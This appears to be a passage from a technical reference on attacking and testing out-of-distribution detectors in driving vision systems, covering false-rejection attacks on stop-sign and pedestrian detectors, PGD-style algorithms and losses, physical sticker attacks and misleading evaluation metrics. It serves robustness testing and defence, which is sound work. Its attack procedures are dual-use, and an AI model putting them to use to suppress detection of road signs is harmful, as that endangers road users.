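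Lowering the penalty for a rejection as the change to the input grows also has a problem, because the harm the rejection causes may not shrink. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues justify the lower penalty on the grounds that inputs with large changes are harder to classify correctly, so rejection may be the best option left. But if a car drives through a junction because its detector rejected a stop sign that any driver could read, the accident is equally bad whether the change was 1/255 or 8/255.

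For a system like SMIRK, in which a rejection suppresses braking, it seems more appropriate to apply the full penalty for rejection whenever a person would still recognise the object after the change. A penalty that falls as the change grows makes more sense where rejection leads to an easy and safe fallback. Engineers who do not yet know how large the penalty should be can follow the researchers' suggestion and report the error rate for a range of values of α. Rejecting an image then counts as an error for changes up to αε, and accepting it with a wrong label counts as an error for changes up to ε.

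### How much robustness a requirement demands

Some of these requirements are harder to meet than others. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if a classifier may reject altered images and is robust to changes up to ε, one can use it to construct an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that is robust to changes up to ε/2.

The construction works as follows. Suppose the attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2, to x̂.

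1. If the original model accepts x̂, the new model returns its label.
2. If the original model rejects x̂, the new model searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the original model accepts. At least one exists, namely x itself.
3. Any image found in this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The original model is robust up to ε and has accepted this image, so it must have labelled it correctly. The new model returns that label.

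The search would take far too long to run, so the proof does not provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to check published claims. If a defence with a reject option claims 90% robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the proof implies that a slow classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255 exists, when the best known classifiers reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published defences, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow model with a reject option that is robust up to ε.

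Tramèr's definition of robustness counts rejecting an altered image as a success. A model can satisfy it and still reject every altered stop sign, so a good result by this standard is not evidence that the model resists false rejection.

We can use the analysis by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues to work out what a stricter requirement would entail. Suppose a two-class classifier rejects every image within δε of the boundary between the classes, and let d be the distance from a correctly labelled clean image to that boundary.

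- No change up to αε can cause a rejection if d > (α + δ)ε, because the altered image then stays more than δε from the boundary.
- No change up to ε can get a wrong label accepted if d > (1 − δ)ε, because the attacker has to cross the boundary and then go another δε beyond it.

The best choice of δ makes the two limits equal, which gives δ = (1 − α)/2 and

d > (1 + α)ε/2

With α = 0, the limit is ε/2, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's proof. With α = 1, the system may never reject an altered image within the budget, and the limit is the full ε. For ε = 8/255, the requirements look like this:

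| Largest change that must not cause a rejection | Distance from the boundary that clean images need |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 4/255 |
| 1/255 | 4.5/255 |
| 4/255 | 6/255 |
| 8/255 | 8/255 |

By this calculation, ruling out false rejections after a change of one brightness step raises the required distance by only an eighth. A team that already has a robust classifier should probably require at least this level of protection. The calculation assumes that the system uses the exact distance to the boundary, which a PGD search can only approximate.

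It also covers only attacks on familiar images. An OOD detector has to accept altered legitimate inputs and reject altered OOD inputs. If it must do both for changes up to ε, it is a two-class classifier that has to be robust at the full ε, and it does not benefit from the factor of two. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues noted in 2023 that even the best adversarially trained classifiers struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Telling signs from mailboxes may be much easier than telling ten classes apart, but a claim of near-perfect robustness in both directions at 8/255 would still deserve close scrutiny.

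### Changes to real signs

In 2017 there was good reason to doubt that altering a sign could fool a detector on a moving camera. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* describes an attack that pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero so that it would detect nothing. This resembles a false-rejection attack more closely than most sign attacks do, because it makes the sign disappear instead of changing it into a different sign. The researchers printed altered and unaltered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them at two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by an iterative attack and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect.

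The evidence is weaker than it looks because YOLO missed about seven in ten unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, leaving few detections for the attack to suppress. The distances are also short. A sheet of A4 at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 30-inch stop sign at 5 metres, but a car has to react from much further away.

Greater distance sometimes helped the attacker. The researchers also altered signs to mislead a separate sign classifier, using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 51 brightness steps, and then ran YOLO on photographs of the printed signs. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30%. The researchers attribute this to the coarser patterns produced by the attack on the classifier, which remain visible from further away. An attacker who knows the distance at which a system makes its decision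 could therefore try to choose a pattern that works at that distance.

Soon afterwards, Evtimov and colleagues reported altered stop signs that a classifier mislabelled from a range of distances and angles. They either covered the sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign or placed stickers at chosen points. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), who had run the earlier experiments, doubted this result. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another object-detection network, on the published images and videos. Both networks detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

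Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to cropping. Evtimov and colleagues had cut out each sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. If the crop is accurate, this removes much of the effect of distance and angle. An object-detection network has to find the sign itself, and its boxes never fit exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. Lu and colleagues add that an attack on a classifier of closely cropped signs poses no particular threat, because no application needs such a classifier on its own.

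This objection is weaker for some OOD detectors. SMIRK's cage scores a crop that YOLO supplies, and an attacker who targets the cage does not need to stop YOLO from finding the pedestrian. Cropping removes some of the variation that made the early attacks fail. YOLO's bounding boxes would still shift from frame to frame, which should make the attack harder, but it is unclear by how much.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs without knowing how the car's software worked, and reported that the signs consistently misled the system in real driving conditions.

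Earlier research had reported cheap physical changes that could hide a critical sign from recognition models, but mostly from academic ones. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested such attacks on four commercial cars, and 28 of the 30 combinations it tried failed. The other two, both attacks on stop signs, succeeded in all three trials. That does not show much about their reliability, since an attack that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three trials about one time in twenty.

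The paper suggests that many attacks failed because of "spatial memorization". Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory at that location for a while, even if later frames no longer show it clearly. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to succeed in every frame until the car no longer needs it. SMIRK's rule stores rejections instead, so a single rejected frame can be enough for the attack to succeed. A manufacturer who adds an OOD detector to a sign-recognition system should check whether the system stores recognitions or rejections, since this could matter more than the choice of score.

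All of these experiments target classifiers, object-detection networks or complete sign-recognition systems. None isolates an OOD detector and measures how often a physical change makes it reject a sign. The tests on commercial cars cannot measure this either, because an observer who sees the car miss a sign cannot tell whether the software failed to find the sign or found it and then discarded it.

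A physical attack might be easier against an OOD detector than against a classifier. A pattern that changes a label has to make the network output a wrong class from many viewpoints, whereas making the sign look unusual may be enough to cause a rejection. SMIRK's cage, for example, rejected a construction worker although nobody had designed his clothes to mislead it. An attacker might therefore succeed by trying a few stickers, without any optimisation.

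A pixel budget does not cover a white sticker on a red sign, which can change some pixels by 200 brightness steps, so a detector's resistance at 8/255 is no evidence about stickers. The sign still means "stop", so the sticker belongs to Ω as Chen and colleagues define it, and the detector should accept the sign. They leave meaning-preserving changes outside a pixel budget to future work. Engineers who need an answer sooner could list alterations that leave a sign easy for drivers to read, such as stickers, fading, dirt and partial shade, and require the detector to accept signs with each of them, in addition to any pixel budget.

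## Building the attack as a test

Small pixel changes are the easiest alterations to test, because a program can search for the most harmful one. The search fits into a short procedure:

1. Take the score that the deployed detector compares with its threshold, including any processing of the image that comes first.
2. Choose a loss, a quantity that the search can follow step by step to lower this score.
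3. Start from a legitimate image that the detector accepts, and search for a harmful change within the budget.
4. Round the altered image to whole brightness steps, run it through the deployed system and compare the score with the deployed threshold.

The last step should use the threshold that engineers set on clean images. If they reset it so that 95% of the altered images pass, they hide the false rejections that the test is meant to count. Without the rounding, the search may rely on fractions of a brightness step that an 8-bit image cannot store.

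### From the score to a loss

The obvious loss is the score itself. This works well for the energy score but less well for MSP, because the softmax flattens out when the network is nearly certain. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.02 at 98% confidence and 0.00001 at 99.999%. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small slope does no harm until it is so small that rounding errors can determine the sign.

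For detectors based on softmax confidence, Chen and colleagues instead use the cross-entropy between the network's output and equal probabilities for all K classes:

ℓ(x) = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x)

This loss is lowest when every class has probability 1/K, which is also where MSP is lowest. Its slope with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/K. With ten classes and 98% confidence, the slope for the top class is 0.88, so the slope can guide the search even when the network is very confident.

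Other detectors need other losses. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define a successful attack as one that moves an input across the threshold, and they fit the loss to each detector they attack. For the scores in this reference, suitable choices are:

| Score | What the search should lower |
|---|---|
| MSP | cross-entropy between the softmax output and equal probabilities |
| ODIN | gap between the largest and the average logit, after the nudge |
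| Energy | the score itself |
| Mahalanobis | output of the logistic regression, after the nudge |
| Autoencoder | minus the reconstruction error |

Sign errors are easy to make here. In *HALO*, for example, a high score means OOD, so the same attack has to raise it. Checking a few images before a long run will show whether the search moves the score towards rejection.

### Algorithm 1: attacking softmax confidence

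Chen and colleagues give their attack on softmax-based detectors as a short algorithm. For an in-distribution image x, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random change δ within the budget ε.
2. Add it to the image: x′ = x + δ.
3. Compute the loss ℓ(x′) given above.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount ξ in the direction that lowers the loss: δ′ = δ − ξ · sign(∇ℓ(x′)).
5. Cut δ′ back so that no value changes by more than ε or leaves the valid range. The result is the new δ.
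6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the search has taken m steps, then return the last δ.

For an OOD image, only the loss differs. The algorithm lowers the entropy of the output, which makes the network more certain of a single class.

In the main experiments, ε and ξ are both 1/255 and m is 10, with one random start per image. The step is as large as the whole budget, which makes the search coarse, but the attack still broke the undefended detectors.

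Ignoring ODIN's temperature, as this attack does, probably costs little. At a temperature as high as T = 1000, ODIN's score is approximately

S ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ the average. The loss in Algorithm 1 can be rewritten as log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄, and when one logit is well above the rest, the first term is almost equal to z_max. Algorithm 1 therefore lowers nearly the same gap that ODIN measures. The nudge, which Algorithm 1 also ignores, is harder to dismiss, since it changes the image that the network finally scores.

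### Why many tiny changes add up

A two-class linear classifier shows how a change of one brightness step can have such a large effect. Let z be the difference between the two logits, so the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose each value has a weight of +0.3 or −0.3 in z, z = 4 for the clean image, and the detector rejects anything below 90% confidence. The detector accepts the clean image, which has 98% confidence.

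Changing one value by 1/255 changes z by only about 0.0012. But the attacker can choose a direction for each value separately, lowering those with a positive weight and raising those with a negative one. All 3,072 effects then point the same way:

Δz = −ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = −(1/255) × 3,072 × 0.3 = −3.61

This lowers z from 4 to 0.39 and the confidence from 98% to 60%. The detector rejects the image, although the label has not changed, because z is still positive. (The calculation assumes that no value is already at the end of its range.)

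A confidence of 90% corresponds to z = 2.20, so changing only 1,533 of the values, about half of them, by one step each is enough.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the individual changes cancel out. If every value moves by one step in a random direction, z typically changes by about 0.0012 × √3,072 = 0.065 and the confidence stays at 98%, so testing with random noise can't replace a search.

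A larger change can also undo the attack. If every value moves by 2/255 in the harmful direction, z falls to −3.23, the network is 96% confident in the wrong class, and the detector accepts the image again. An attack that only tries to lower the logit of the original class can therefore miss the false rejection. The loss in Algorithm 1 avoids this in principle because it is lowest at z = 0, but large steps can still overshoot that point. With a budget of 2/255 and steps of 1/255 from the clean image, z alternates between 0.39 and −3.23. After ten steps it is at −3.23, so the test records an acceptance even though every odd-numbered step produced a rejection.

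Real networks are not linear and usually have more than two classes, so the effect will rarely be so extreme. Still, using smaller steps and keeping the lowest-scoring image from the whole search instead of the last one takes almost no extra effort.

### Algorithm 2: attacking the Mahalanobis detector

Algorithm 2 attacks the output of the logistic regression that combines the Mahalanobis scores M_l of the different layers:

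p(x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ_l α_l M_l(x′) + b)))

Here α_l is the weight of layer l and b is a constant. For an in-distribution image, the loss is −log p(x′), and the search increases this loss instead of decreasing it, which lowers p. The random start, the number of steps and the cut back to the budget are the same as in Algorithm 1. Copying the update line from Algorithm 1 without changing the sign will make the detector more likely to accept the image.

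Chen and colleagues state that their attack leaves out the detector's input preprocessing, an ODIN-style nudge that the deployed detector computes separately for each layer. They chose the nudge's size η from 21 values between 0 and 0.004, the largest of which is slightly more than the attacker's entire budget of 1/255.

The nudge does not necessarily cancel the attack. If the score were linear, the nudge would raise every score by the same amount, clean or attacked. Engineers set the threshold on nudged clean images, so it would rise equally, and the attack would work as well as before. But in a real network, the gradient at the nudged image differs from the gradient at the original, so an attack that ignores the nudge may move some pixels the wrong way.

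The omission is easy to fix. Small changes to the image usually leave the signs in the nudge unchanged, so the gradient of the nudged score is almost everywhere the plain gradient taken at the nudged image. A tester can compute the nudge for each layer, take the gradient at the nudged image and apply it to the unnudged image, which requires extra gradient computations at every step. Even the incomplete attack seriously degraded the detector, and a complete one would probably degrade it at least as much.

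### Attacks that keep the label on purpose

In the linear example, the label stayed the same because the budget ran out before z reached zero. Some attacks deliberately preserve the label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, argue that operators who monitor a model's accuracy would notice an ordinary attack, but not one that changes only the model's confidence.

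ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation) computes the gradient of the confidence once, then takes a single step of size ε that lowers the confidence if the classifier labelled the image correctly and raises it otherwise. If the step changes the classifier's label, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every step changes the label. ACE needs the true labels, though another accurate model could supply a good approximation.

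The researchers ran ACE on five networks, using the 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet. They measured the error rate among the predictions that a user would accept, averaged over all confidence thresholds. For EfficientNetB0, with full access to the network and ε = 0.005 (about 1.3 brightness steps), this average rose from 6.9% to 55.3%, while accuracy stayed at 77.67%. Almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

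That is close to the worst possible result, which occurs when all of a model's errors rank above all its correct predictions. For a model with error rate e, the average is then e + e · log(1/e), which is 55.8% for EfficientNetB0.

These figures do not measure how many correctly labelled images a fixed threshold would reject, because ACE both raises confidence in wrong labels and lowers confidence in correct ones. A test for false rejections only needs to lower confidence in correct labels. At ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step, ACE still raised EfficientNetB0's average error to 29.2%, but rounding to whole brightness steps would erase so small a change.

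ACE also provides a reason to try more than one loss. One version of SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides whether to reject, had an error of 0.67% among accepted images. Attacking the softmax confidence raised that error to 8.29%, while attacking the rejection output raised it to 7.72%, even though SelectiveNet should be most vulnerable to an attack on the rejection output. The difference is small, and a longer search might reverse it. A tester can run both attacks and keep whichever gives the lower deployed score.

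In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) ran an underconfidence attack that reduces the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the next most likely class. Their algorithm keeps a change to the input only if it shrinks the gap and preserves the label, and it stops when the gap falls below 0.01. They ran it with PGD and with Square Attack, a black-box method that tests changes using only the model's output.

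The black-box version lowered the average confidence of a ResNet-50 on German traffic signs from 98.0% to 59.1%, using an average of 198 queries per image (median 103). Accuracy stayed at 97.2%. The attack needed so few queries partly because its budget was large. It used ε = 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, which the paper counts as a low noise level, so these query counts do not carry over to a budget of 1/255.

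Trying to make all the class probabilities equal is a better way to cause a rejection than reducing the gap between the top class and its closest rival. The gap-reducing attack stops once two classes are nearly tied, possibly with almost 50% each, so it may stop too early if the detector's threshold is 40%. With 43 kinds of sign, a search for equal probabilities could in principle push the confidence down to 2.3%. Requiring the label to stay the same also restricts the search, which makes sense only if the attacker fears that someone will check the labels. An engineer who wants to know how many images an attacker could get rejected should drop this requirement and record separately how often the label changes.

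Obadinma and colleagues also found it easier to lower confidence than to raise it. On traffic signs with about 90% confidence, the attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 12 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 99 to raise it by the same amount. This suggests that false rejections may be easier to cause than false acceptances, at least for MSP, although the comparison is uneven because probabilities bunch up near 100%. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% lowers z by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 2.4.

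Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, define an underconfidence attack without any condition on the label. For an uncertainty measure U, the attacker looks for

δ = arg max U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

They classify this as a threat to availability, since downstream users or software would start to ignore the model's outputs. In one of their examples, a doctor has to spend extra time on diagnoses that the system wrongly marks as uncertain. They formulated this attack but tested only the opposite one, which lowers the uncertainty.

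The follow-up, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the earlier treatment was only theoretical and runs the attack. The loss is cross-entropy with equal class probabilities, as in Algorithm 1 for in-distribution images. The attack takes 150 PGD steps against each of 23 adversarially trained networks, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The paper's general formula swaps the names of the two attacks, but the specific losses that follow it are correct.

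On several of the CIFAR-10 networks, this attack left some images with an entropy near 0.1 and raised others to about 1.6, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.3. This split matters to an attacker who can choose the image, and an average would hide it. The paper reports entropy and calibration under the attack but sets no rejection threshold, so it does not measure false rejections directly.

### How a test can give false comfort

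When a search misses harmful changes, the easiest cause to detect is too few steps. If doubling the number of steps gets noticeably more images rejected, the first search stopped too early. In 2024, Ledda and colleagues chose 150 steps after checking that the loss had settled for all examples. In the black-box experiments by Obadinma and colleagues, the damage began to level off at about 500 iterations.

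The step size also matters because, together with the number of steps, it limits how far the attack can move a pixel. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.5/255 for a budget of 8/255. A pixel can travel 20/255 in total, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255. With only 15 such steps, it could move at most 7.5/255 and would not reach the edge of the budget.

A search from a single starting point can get stuck and miss a harmful change. One sign of this is that a second random start gets different images rejected. A tester should therefore count an image as a failure if any start gets it rejected. If two starts each get 30% of the images rejected, the combined share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, but the average would be 30% regardless.

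Hidden gradients are harder to spot. Some networks have gradients that are zero, noisy or misleading, so PGD makes little progress even though harmful changes exist. In the 2024 experiments by Ledda and colleagues, one network looked exceptionally robust. The average range over which an attacker could move its entropy was 0.149, while the next best CIFAR-10 network had 0.335. The researchers marked the result as unreliable because this type of network is known to obscure its gradients. The best attack known on its labels used changes computed on another model. An unusually good result is therefore a reason to look more closely, and several checks can help:

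- A black-box attack should not do more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget.
- Many small steps should work at least as well as one large step.
- A larger budget should never reduce the number of rejections, as long as the search keeps the best change it has found.
- With a budget of 128/255, the search can turn any image into a plain grey square. If the detector still accepts nearly everything, either the search is broken or the detector accepts grey squares.

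Another common mistake is to attack a score other than the one the detector uses. Stoica and colleagues tested their smoothed detector with 40-step attacks that used gradients of the plain score. The smoothed score depends on many noisy copies of the image, so the change that lowers the plain score most may not lower the smoothed score most. The detector withstood these attacks, but an attacker who takes the smoothing into account could do better.

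A tester can spot the mismatch by recording both scores during the search. If the plain score drops sharply and the deployed score hardly moves, the next step is to attack the deployed score directly. For a smoothed detector, the tester can do this by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image. With 25 copies, a 40-step search needs 1,000 gradient computations instead of 40, which may be one reason testers skip the averaging.

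### Black-box and transferred attacks

Black-box attacks and transferred attacks, which use changes computed on a different network, are usually weaker than white-box attacks. For example, in the transferred version of ACE, Galil and El-Yaniv computed changes on ten ResNet50 networks and applied them to other models, using the target only to look up its labels. At ε = 0.005, the average error rose to 43.7% when the target was also a ResNet50 but only to 18.5% for EfficientNetB0. With ε ten times larger, the error for EfficientNetB0 reached 30.1%, well below the 55.3% of the white-box attack. A manufacturer that uses a common architecture therefore seems to help the attacker, even if it keeps the weights secret.

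Obadinma and colleagues found a similar loss of strength on CIFAR-100. Changes computed with PGD on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, lowered a ResNet-50's average confidence from 91.6% to 72.9%, while a direct black-box attack on the ResNet-50 lowered it to 46.5%.

*RODEO* (2025) tested its own detector on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Average detection performance was 95.6% without an attack, 94.3% under a black-box attack, 87.2% under PGD with 1,000 steps, and 87.6% under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The black-box attack did the least damage, as one would expect if the gradients are not hidden. Running only that attack would have shown a loss of 1.3 points instead of the 8.4 found with PGD.

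Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran black-box attacks on their detector to rule out hidden gradients, and they report that it also resists transferred attacks. This is a useful check on the white-box results, but it would be weak evidence on its own, since a transferred attack can fail just because the network it was built on differs from the target.

Li and colleagues criticise other studies of OOD detectors for using only one type of PGD attack. They test five attacks and report the average score across six conditions, one of which is no attack. Using several attacks is an improvement, but averaging them does not suit a security test, because the attacker can choose the one that works. A detector that scores 95% in five of the conditions and 20% in the sixth still averages 82.5%. It is better to count an image as a failure if any of the attacks gets it rejected.

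## Measuring false rejections under attack

Once an attack has run, the tester has to turn a set of altered images and their scores into a result. An operator mainly needs the false-rejection rate at the deployed threshold, with only legitimate inputs attacked:

FRR(ε) = share of legitimate inputs x for which some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives S(x + δ) < τ

Here τ is the deployed system's threshold, which engineers set on clean data before the attack. They have little choice, because nobody knows in advance what an attacker will send. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which describes a detector for attacked images, gives the same reason for setting its threshold on clean images only.

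The formula uses no OOD inputs, so an operator can measure this rate without collecting any. The usual metrics need an OOD test set, and their values depend on which one the researchers picked.

A search for attacks can only give a lower bound on the false rejection rate under attack. If the test starts from images that the detector accepts, the result also leaves out the legitimate images that the detector rejects without an attack. For example, if the detector rejects 5% of clean images and the attack succeeds on 60% of the rest, the total rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 62%.

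A tester who stores the lowest deployed score found for each image can later compute the false rejection rate under attack for any threshold τ without repeating the search. This is useful if the operators are still deciding where to set τ.

### How the usual metrics can hide false rejections

Suppose every legitimate input scores 0.9, every OOD input scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8, so the detector makes no errors. If an attack lowers every legitimate score to 0.7, the detector rejects every legitimate input, but AUROC is still 100% because 0.7 is higher than 0.6.

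FPR at 95% TPR doesn't reveal the problem either. To compute it, the tester lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 so that it accepts 95% of the attacked legitimate inputs. All OOD inputs still score below 0.7, so the FPR is 0%, but the deployed system still uses a threshold of 0.8 and rejects every input.

The table shows this case and some variations. At the deployed threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts no OOD inputs in any of them.

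| Legitimate scores | OOD scores | Legitimate inputs rejected at 0.8 | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no attack) | 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 for 94% of inputs, 0.55 for 6% | 0.6 | 6% | 94% | 100% |

When the attack lowers the legitimate scores to 0.55, the FPR jumps to 100%, even though the detector accepts no OOD inputs at its original threshold. The tester has lowered the threshold to 0.55 to keep the attacked legitimate inputs, which also lets the OOD inputs pass, so the false rejections show up in the FPR as false acceptances.

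In the row with an OOD score of 0.75, the attacker alters both kinds of input. Raising the OOD scores from 0.6 to 0.75 changes nothing at the deployed threshold but lowers AUROC from 100% to 0%.

FPR can also exaggerate the damage. In the last row, the attack makes the detector reject only 6% of legitimate inputs, but this lowers the 95% threshold to 0.55 and raises the FPR to 100%. A high FPR under attack can therefore occur whether the false-rejection rate is 6% or 100%.

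### Results with both kinds of input attacked

Chen and colleagues tested existing detectors with a budget of 1/255 and 10 search steps. The table shows their results for two in-distribution datasets, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10, as percentages averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Data and detector | FPR, no attack | FPR, attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | Detection error, attack |
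|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, MSP | 1.13 | 97.59 | 98.45 | 73.27 | 26.02 |
| GTSRB, ODIN | 1.42 | 75.94 | 98.81 | 75.41 | 24.87 |
| GTSRB, Mahalanobis | 1.31 | 100.00 | 98.29 | 70.45 | 29.80 |
| GTSRB, outlier exposure | 0.02 | 25.85 | 99.92 | 96.09 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 51.67 | 99.98 | 91.61 | 10.34 | 50.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ODIN | 25.76 | 93.45 | 93.92 | 28.45 | 46.73 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 31.01 | 89.75 | 88.53 | 32.54 | 44.30 |
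| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 4.47 | 99.99 | 98.54 | 25.13 | 50.00 |

The researchers attacked the traffic signs and the OOD images at the same time. The 97.59% in the first row is the share of altered OOD images that pass after the threshold has moved, not the share of signs rejected. The AUROC of 73.27% means that an altered sign still scores higher than an altered OOD image in nearly three quarters of pairs. The lowest-scoring 5% of signs probably cause much of the rise in FPR.

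The detection error that Chen and colleagues report gives a little more information about false rejections. It is the lowest average of the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates that any threshold could achieve, so the two rates at the deployed threshold must add up to at least twice the detection error. For MSP on traffic signs, the sum is at least 52%. The published figures do not show how much of it comes from rejected signs and how much from accepted foreign objects.

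On CIFAR-10, MSP and outlier exposure both have a detection error of 50%. This is the worst possible value, because any detector can reach 50% by accepting everything. It means that the two error rates add up to at least 100% at every threshold. If the deployed threshold accepted only 30% of the altered OOD images, it would reject at least 70% of the altered legitimate ones.

Chen and colleagues also plot the scores for outlier exposure, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. Under attack, the legitimate scores move towards 0 and the OOD scores towards 1. This is more direct evidence of false rejection than anything in the table, since a legitimate image with a very low score would fall below any sensible threshold. The plot covers only one pair of datasets, though, and does not give a false rejection rate.

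Outlier exposure seems to hold up well on traffic signs at 1/255, but much less so at 2/255. Its FPR rises from 25.85% to 96.79%, while its AUROC falls from 96.09% to 83.06% and its detection error rises to 16.09%. The failure looks complete judging by the FPR alone, but the damage looks moderate judging by the AUROC. Neither metric measures how many signs the deployed detector would reject. That number could be high even at 1/255, because if a network is very confident about clean signs, the fifth percentile of its scores is close to 1, so a modest drop in confidence is enough for a rejection.

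Chen and colleagues tested five undefended detectors with CIFAR-10 and a budget of 4/255, and AUROC was below 3% for all five. They ran each experiment once with a fixed random seed, so small differences between detectors mean little. The results leave little doubt that tiny changes badly damage these detectors, but they do not show how much of the damage is false rejections.

### Attacking one kind of input at a time

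In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of attacking only the legitimate images, only the OOD images, or both, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For existing detectors, the attack took 10 steps from one random start, and the results are averages over eight OOD datasets.

The table gives their AUROC for CIFAR-10, in percent. The first four detectors use a vision transformer. Relative Mahalanobis takes the distance to the nearest class average and subtracts the distance to the average of all training images. OpenGAN trains a separate network to tell real training images from generated ones.

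| Detector | No attack | Legitimate images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| OpenMax | 98.4 | 34.6 | 29.1 | 0.4 |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| OpenGAN on pixels | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

MSP and Mahalanobis look equally bad when the attacker alters both legitimate and OOD images. When the attacker alters only one kind, MSP does worse on attacked OOD images and Mahalanobis does worse on attacked legitimate ones. Mahalanobis also has the best result without an attack, so an engineer who chose a detector by its clean performance would pick one of the most vulnerable to attacks that lower scores.

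(The OpenGAN figures need some caution. Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed its original evaluation procedure, which they criticise for leaking information between images in the same batch.)

The results are much worse when both legitimate and OOD images are attacked because the attacker effectively has twice the budget. An attacker who can alter both images in a pair only has to move each score part of the way to reverse their order. This makes sense as a stress test of the ranking, but an attacker who wants a stop sign rejected gains nothing from also altering an OOD image, such as one of a mailbox.

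Attacking legitimate and OOD inputs separately also reveals defences that work for only one of them. ATOM, a defence that trains only against altered OOD inputs, has an AUROC of 72.8% on CIFAR-100 when the attacker alters OOD images and 8.9% when the attacker alters legitimate ones.

More recently, Stoica and colleagues ran 40-step attacks on a ResNet-18. Only their PGD-min results are evidence about false rejection, because PGD-max doesn't alter the legitimate images. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets, for some of the undefended detectors they tested. The fDBD score estimates how far an input is from the boundaries between classes.

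| Detector | CIFAR-10, 4/255: PGD-min | CIFAR-10, 4/255: PGD-max | CIFAR-100, 8/255: PGD-min | CIFAR-100, 8/255: PGD-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73 | 25.06 | 18.46 | 5.73 |
| Energy | 51.22 | 22.85 | 2.11 | 5.23 |
| ODIN | 50.43 | 25.85 | 4.75 | 10.90 |
| fDBD | 58.89 | 43.52 | 11.03 | 11.02 |

On CIFAR-10, raising OOD scores harms every detector in the table more than lowering legitimate scores does. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that it is easier to get a foreign object accepted than a legitimate input rejected. But on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, lowering legitimate scores harms energy and ODIN more. The prediction does not seem to hold in general, so a team should test its own detector against both attacks.

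Even this comparison is rough, because AUROC depends on how widely the scores of the unattacked inputs are spread, as well as on how far the attack moves the scores of the others. An attack with an AUROC of 48.73% may still cause as many errors at the deployed threshold as one with an AUROC of 25.06%, or more.

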